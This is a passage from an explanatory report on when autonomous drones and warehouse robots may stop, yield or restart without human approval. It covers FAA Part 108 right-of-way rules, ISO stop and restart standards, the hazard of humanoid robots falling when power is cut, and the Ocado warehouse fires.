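Under this arrangement, a drone over open countryside could use just a radio receiver to detect aircraft that broadcast. It would not need radar to detect those that don't, because their pilots would have to avoid the drone.

AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period* reports that the FAA received about 3,100 submissions and that more than half of the comments concerned the right of way. Many objected that the rules would vary confusingly from place to place and that requiring crewed aircraft to yield to drones was impractical. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association said the two Amazon drones that hit the same crane were a sign of a "systemic problem" that needed examining first.

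The practical objection is strong. FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away. If a light aircraft at 100 knots meets an MK30 flying head-on at 67 mph (30 m/s), they close at 81 m/s, so the pilot would have to spot the drone from about 1 km away. A pilot busy spraying crops could easily miss something that small.

The main reply is that crewed aircraft can avoid the problem by broadcasting their position. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that participants in FAA meetings with drone manufacturers suggested portable devices for aircraft without built-in ADS-B. This would probably prevent more collisions than asking pilots to look harder. But it shifts part of the cost of drone safety onto people who don't benefit from the drones, and it fails whenever a device is broken or switched off. A drone that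 can detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting should avoid it, whoever has the right of way.

Operators mainly object to the delay and to the current permit system. NBAA (2025), the US business aviation association, accepts waivers for a new industry but calls them "never a long-term solution". In *Beyond Line of Sight*, the Washington think tank CSIS also expects standing rules to help emergency services, farmers and companies that inspect infrastructure.

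In January 2026, the FAA asked for more comments on right of way and detect-and-avoid, but allowed only two weeks. It refused to extend the comment period, arguing that people had already discussed these subjects and that operators were waiting for the rule. The FAA missed the deadline that a presidential order had set for the final rule. DroneXL (2026) gives that deadline as 1 February 2026, while DLA Piper had calculated 2 April.

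Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July. Its contents were not yet public, so the right-of-way provisions may have changed. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the rule was still under review and that a timeline set by Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue it. The article also says the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

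### The European duty to be able to intervene

The European Union's drone regulation, 2019/947, puts more emphasis on the remote pilot. It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the pilot cannot intervene in the flight. In the *open* category, which covers low-risk flights that need no permission, the pilot must be able to keep control of the drone except when the link is lost. Drones in this category may follow a programmed route but may not fly autonomously.

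Riskier flights usually need permission from the national authority. The regulation allows these flights to be autonomous, but the operator must make sure someone is responsible for the tasks a pilot would normally do.

The duty to be able to intervene only requires that the pilot can override the drone, so the drone may turn away from a helicopter without permission. This rule is sensible for one pilot with one drone, but it does little to ensure that the pilot has time to use the override. Someone flying 20 drones may be able to take control of any one of them and still be unable to help when a storm disrupts them all at once.

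## Warehouse robots: stopping without permission, restarting with it

Most warehouse robots, unlike fixed-wing drones, can stand still for as long as necessary. They also move at about walking pace, so a needless stop seldom hurts anyone. Industrial safety rules therefore require a robot to stop by itself when it detects a person in danger or a fault. Engineers call this a *protective stop*. Restarting can be more dangerous because someone may be standing where the sensors can't detect them, so some restarts need a deliberate human command.

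Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover most of these machines. ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless trucks, such as those that carry pallets between shelves, and ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots, which are mostly robotic arms.

The duty to stop has become stricter. An older European standard required only that a truck's sensors send a signal that enabled the brakes to stop it. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a testing company's guide to the first edition of ISO 3691-4, explains that the truck must now stop before it or its load touches a stationary person. Manufacturers therefore have to assess the sensors, controls and brakes together.

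The sensors and the brake control must each reach "performance level d", which allows at most about one dangerous failure per million hours. In a fleet of 200 trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year, that means up to about one dangerous sensor failure and one dangerous brake-control failure a year. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the truck's way at the time. The standard sets no such level for steering, so it relies on trucks stopping for people rather than swerving around them.

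### Three ways to stop

A protective stop is automatic, whereas a person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually by pressing a large red button. Either can work in different ways. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

| Stop category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once. | A small conveyor |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the motors lose power. | A fast robot arm |
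| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the motors keep their power. | A truck pausing for someone to pass |

The category numbers are not a safety ranking. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that a faulty controller cannot set the machine moving again. Category 2 suits short pauses, as long as a safety system checks that the machine stays still.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also has a *normal stop* for ending work when nothing is wrong. IBF Solutions, which makes machine-safety software, explains that a normal stop should not release the robot's load by accident and should discourage people from using the emergency stop as an ordinary off switch. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak version of the standard, lists normal, operational (a pause with the power still on) and emergency stops under separate clauses.

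### How much space a stop needs

ISO 13855 covers how far from a dangerous machine its sensors must detect an approaching person. The familiar form of its formula is:

S = K × T + C

- S is the minimum distance between the danger and the place where the sensor detects the person.
- K is how fast the person approaches. The standard uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a hand reaching towards a machine close by.
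- T is the total time from detection until the machine stands still, including delays in the sensor and the controls.
- C allows for how far someone can reach towards the danger before the sensor detects them. For a scanner at floor level it is 1.2 m, because the scanner detects feet and the person may be leaning forward with an arm out.

If a robot arm takes half a second to stop and a floor-level scanner guards it, S is 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.0 m. If the arm had to wait 3 seconds for someone to approve the stop, T would be 3.5 seconds and S would be 6.8 m, which is more empty floor than most factories have around every robot.

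A mobile robot moves towards the person as well. Suppose it travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s². It covers 0.3 m before braking and 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m while braking, so it stops in 1.05 m. Waiting 3 seconds for confirmation would add 4.5 m. The calculation is the same as for the car and the pedestrian, at a ninth of the speed.

| | Stops at once | Waits 3 s for confirmation |
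|---|---|---|
| Time until the robot stands still | 1.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Distance it travels | 1.05 m | 5.55 m |
| Distance a person walks towards it in that time | 1.9 m | 6.7 m |
| Gap needed between them | 3.0 m | 12.3 m |

The last two rows matter because the duty to stop before contact applies only to a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland lists people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path among the standard's limitations. If someone steps out half a metre ahead of this robot, it hits them at about 1.3 m/s even though it reacts immediately. Slowing down before blind corners helps much more than reacting faster, because at 0.3 m/s the same robot stops within 9 cm.

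### Which restarts can be automatic

Whether a machine can restart by itself depends mainly on whether its sensors would detect someone who was still in danger.

| Why the machine stopped | How it usually restarts |
|---|---|
| A person or object was in its path, and its sensors still cover the path | Automatically, once the path is clear |
| Someone entered a fenced area that the sensors don't fully cover | After a person resets it from outside |
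| Someone pressed the emergency stop | After a person releases and resets the button, then gives a separate start command |
| A safety system failed | After someone has found and repaired the fault |

A driverless truck that has stopped for a passer-by can therefore drive on without permission, usually after a short delay. ISO 3691-4 is stricter when the sensors that detect people are off, as they may have to be when a truck docks at a shelf or conveyor. Under the 2020 edition, the truck could then restart automatically only in specific cases, if it had more than 500 mm of free space ahead or on at least one side and a risk assessment found the restart acceptable. That space gives a person room to stand without being crushed. In the case that TÜV Rheinland reproduces, the truck also had to travel no faster than 0.3 m/s.

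ISO (2023), which replaced that edition, keeps a clause on avoiding automatic restarts and adds requirements for normal and operational stops. According to Pilz, a manufacturer of safety equipment, it also has more detailed requirements for the "active detection field", the area in which a truck is currently checking for people.

ISO 10218 has long allowed a robot arm that holds still while a person is in a shared workspace to resume when the person leaves. But in a fenced cell with a sensor only at the gate, an empty gateway doesn't show that the cell is empty, since the person may have walked through and be kneeling behind the robot. Someone has to look inside and then press a reset button that can't be reached from within the cell. IBF Solutions lists the rules on restart interlocks and resets among those that changed in 2025.

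The cost model leads to much the same division. If an injury is 10,000 times as bad as a robot standing idle for three minutes, a three-minute wait for a human reset is worthwhile when restarting has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone. The chance is probably far lower when working sensors have shown an empty path for two seconds.

Accident records support caution about restarts inside robot cells. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In most cases a stationary robot struck the worker, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. These figures mostly predate today's mobile warehouse robots, so they are a poor guide to how often driverless trucks hurt people.

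### What too many stops cost

Requiring a human reset after every stop would leave robots in a busy warehouse idle for much of the time. Suppose each of 100 robots stops ten times per hour of driving because someone walks past. If a robot restarts by itself and loses 8 seconds each time, it is idle for about 2% of the time. If it waits three minutes for a worker, it is idle for a third of the time. At one minute per reset, the work would occupy eleven people full time, and they would trigger more stops as they walked among the robots.

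In a narrow aisle, one stopped robot blocks every robot behind it. If nine are waiting, a three-minute stop wastes 30 minutes of working time across the ten robots. A manager under pressure to ship orders may respond by shrinking the detection fields or raising the speed limit, and a worker may tape over a sensor.

This is a common problem with older machines. In 2006, the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that workers bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. The estimate came from asking safety specialists, and it covers machine tools rather than warehouse robots, but the motive is the same. Workers disable devices that repeatedly interrupt their work.

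Reliable figures on needless stops in warehouses are hard to find, because a robot that stops for a sheet of plastic film causes no accident to investigate. Operators should be able to count these stops from their own logs. The logs would also show whether a restart rule is too strict, for example if workers reset the same robot 50 times a week and never find anyone near it. After that many needless stops, workers may no longer check for people before restarting the robot.

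### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power makes most machines safer, but it makes a robot that balances on two legs fall over. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) warn that a machine weighing more than 60 kg could trap whatever is underneath it. They put the average humanoid at 163 cm tall and 66 kg. They also point out that most robot standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still.

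By a rough calculation, a rigid robot of that height that starts to topple from a lean of 5 degrees reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, too quickly for anyone to approve a step to regain balance. Its head is then moving at about 25 km/h, though a real robot would buckle at the knees and land less hard.

The fall also enlarges the area people must keep out of. A person standing 1.2 m from a stopped truck is safe, but a humanoid that loses power at that distance can land on them. Its detection field has to cover its stopping distance plus its height.

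*Beyond the Collision*, a supplier's article in Machine Design, argues that cutting power to a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. The danger depends on who is nearby. In an empty fenced area, a fall damages only the robot and perhaps its load, so cutting power immediately (a category 0 stop) may be acceptable. Next to a worker, the robot should use a category 1 stop, in which it takes a step or two, comes to rest, perhaps crouches, and only then switches off.

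Making a humanoid robot stop safely is hard. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the company's humanoid, Digit, with a safety controller outside the robot. If communication failed, Digit fell, so the safety system created a new danger. Agility later put a separate safety computer on board, which can step in if the main control software makes a bad decision, and added a category 1 stop that also works when communication is lost. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that when someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently.

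After someone presses that button, the robot has to move a little more, possibly towards that person, so the designers must choose the movement beforehand and tell workers to expect it. A category 1 stop also needs the battery, motors and balance software to keep working for another second or so. If a fault in one of them caused the emergency, the robot may fall anyway. A second computer helps if the main one fails, but not if a knee motor fails, so people still need to keep their distance.

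Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained at a trade show that humanoids lacked even a basic red stop button. Agility has a commercial interest in presenting safety as a problem its competitors have not solved, but her criticism included the whole industry.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard covers balancing robots in industry. According to a proposal to ISO, ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. Companies were already using balancing robots in their facilities at the time of the proposal.

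The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It will apply to industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It leaves out robots in homes and public places, robots that a person steers continuously, and exoskeletons. A second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots. A separate ISO working draft covers other industrial mobile robots.

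Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, explained the choice of definition in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. It is easier to establish whether a robot may fall without power, which is also what matters when the robot has to stop.

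Work on the standard officially began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft out for consultation, so its requirements could still change substantially. Franklin expects publication around May 2028. Until then, buyers have to judge each manufacturer's own safety case without an agreed test of how the robot behaves when someone presses the emergency stop.

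### Loads and escape routes

A robot carrying a load may also need to stop gently. A stack of boxes tips forward when the deceleration exceeds g × b/h, where g is 9.81 m/s², b is half the depth of the stack, and h is the height of its centre of gravity above the platform. For a stack 0.4 m deep with its centre of gravity 1.2 m up, the limit is about 1.6 m/s², slightly above the braking in the earlier example. Braking at 1 m/s² would be safer for the load, but the robot would then need 1.4 m to stop instead of 1.05 m, so it must either detect obstacles from further away or drive more slowly.

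Stopping does not always end the harm. A truck that has pinned a worker against a shelf has to move away, but its sensors may not show which direction would free the worker. It should wait for a person nearby to command a slow movement, because a wrong guess could crush the worker. A robot arm holding someone against a table presents the same problem, and people need a way to push it back by hand with the motors off.

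A robot stopped in an escape route is a different case, because nobody has to look at the scene to know that it should move. Suppose 200 people must leave through an exit 2 m wide. Planners often assume that about 1.3 people a second can pass through each metre of width, so the exit clears in about 77 seconds. A robot 1 m wide stopped in the exit would double that to 154 seconds, but it could drive 10 m to a parking bay in about 8 seconds.

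The warehouse can approve this movement in advance, as drone operators do with their lost-link plans. Managers choose the parking bays, and the fire alarm sends the robots there with their person sensors still on. The robots have to leave in the first few seconds, because once people fill the corridor, each robot will make a protective stop and stay where it is. Smoke can have the same effect, since a laser scanner may detect it as an obstacle. Traffic software that never lets robots wait in front of an exit is better still. A fire alarm should not trigger an emergency stop that freezes the whole fleet in place.

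### The fires at Ocado's warehouses

Fires at two automated warehouses run by the British online grocer Ocado show how automatic protection and human decisions can interact. In both buildings, robots drove on top of a large grid of storage bins and picked up groceries. The published reports focus on detection, sprinklers and the emergency response, so they provide little evidence about how the robots should stop or restart.

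The first fire began in Andover, in southern England, on 5 February 2019. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes the sequence of events, based partly on Ocado's camera footage.

| Time | What happened | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electric arc during charging sets a robot on fire. The smoke detection system does not respond. | Automatic, but failed |
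| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire. Staff try to put it out. | Human |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers start. | Automatic |
| Later | Staff switch the sprinklers off for 5 minutes, then on again. | Human |
| About 02:45 | Staff call the fire service. | Human |

The fire burned for more than half an hour before anyone noticed it, and staff took about another half hour to call for help. It was deep inside a 6 m high grid that people were not meant to enter. Firefighters from seven services worked for four days, but the building was a total loss. Ocado put the cost at £100 million, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that an electrical fault ignited the plastic lid on top of the robot.

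The smoke detectors failed to activate, and the only backup was a person who happened to look. Switching off the sprinklers overrode a system that had acted first and correctly. The fire service found that the fire grew significantly during those 5 minutes and that the shutdown was a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure to work as designed. The sprinklers were also designed to hold the fire in check until firefighters arrived, so the late call made them less effective.

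It is less clear whether the building would have survived with the sprinklers on. BAFSA, the trade body for British sprinkler companies, says they could have kept the fire small for many hours, and that staff had hoped to put it out themselves. But its members sell sprinklers, and the fire service did not go that far. In its September report, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), the service confirmed that the late call and the shutdown had contributed to the fire's growth, but found it difficult to see how anyone could have prevented the loss. The context suggests this was mainly a judgement on the firefighters' efforts, given what had already happened.

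Staff need some way to turn off sprinklers, since a burst pipe can flood a warehouse that isn't on fire. The switch could be designed so that the water comes back on after a minute unless someone holds it down. The sprinkler system could also have alerted the fire service automatically when it started at 02:26. That would have brought the call forward by 15 to 20 minutes, and staff would not have had to decide whether they needed help while fighting a fire.

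The second fire was at Erith, in south-east London, on 16 July 2021. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that the brigade received the call at 12:42 and had the fire under control by 02:17, more than 13 hours later. About 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, and the brigade had no reports of injuries. The cause was still under investigation at the time of the report.

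Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to a collision between three robots. Ocado said the sprinklers had worked and the fire had damaged less than 1% of the grid. It credited measures it had introduced after a 2019 safety review. The warehouse was operating again within two days.

The Erith warehouse may have survived because nobody switched off the sprinklers, but the fire there also started in the middle of the day, in a building with newer fire protection, and the account of the damage comes from Ocado itself. The brigade's short notice does not give the time when the fire started or when the sprinklers came on, so nobody can compare the human delay with the hour at Andover. Ocado also did not say why three robots on the same grid collided, or whether the others stopped by themselves when the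 collision happened.
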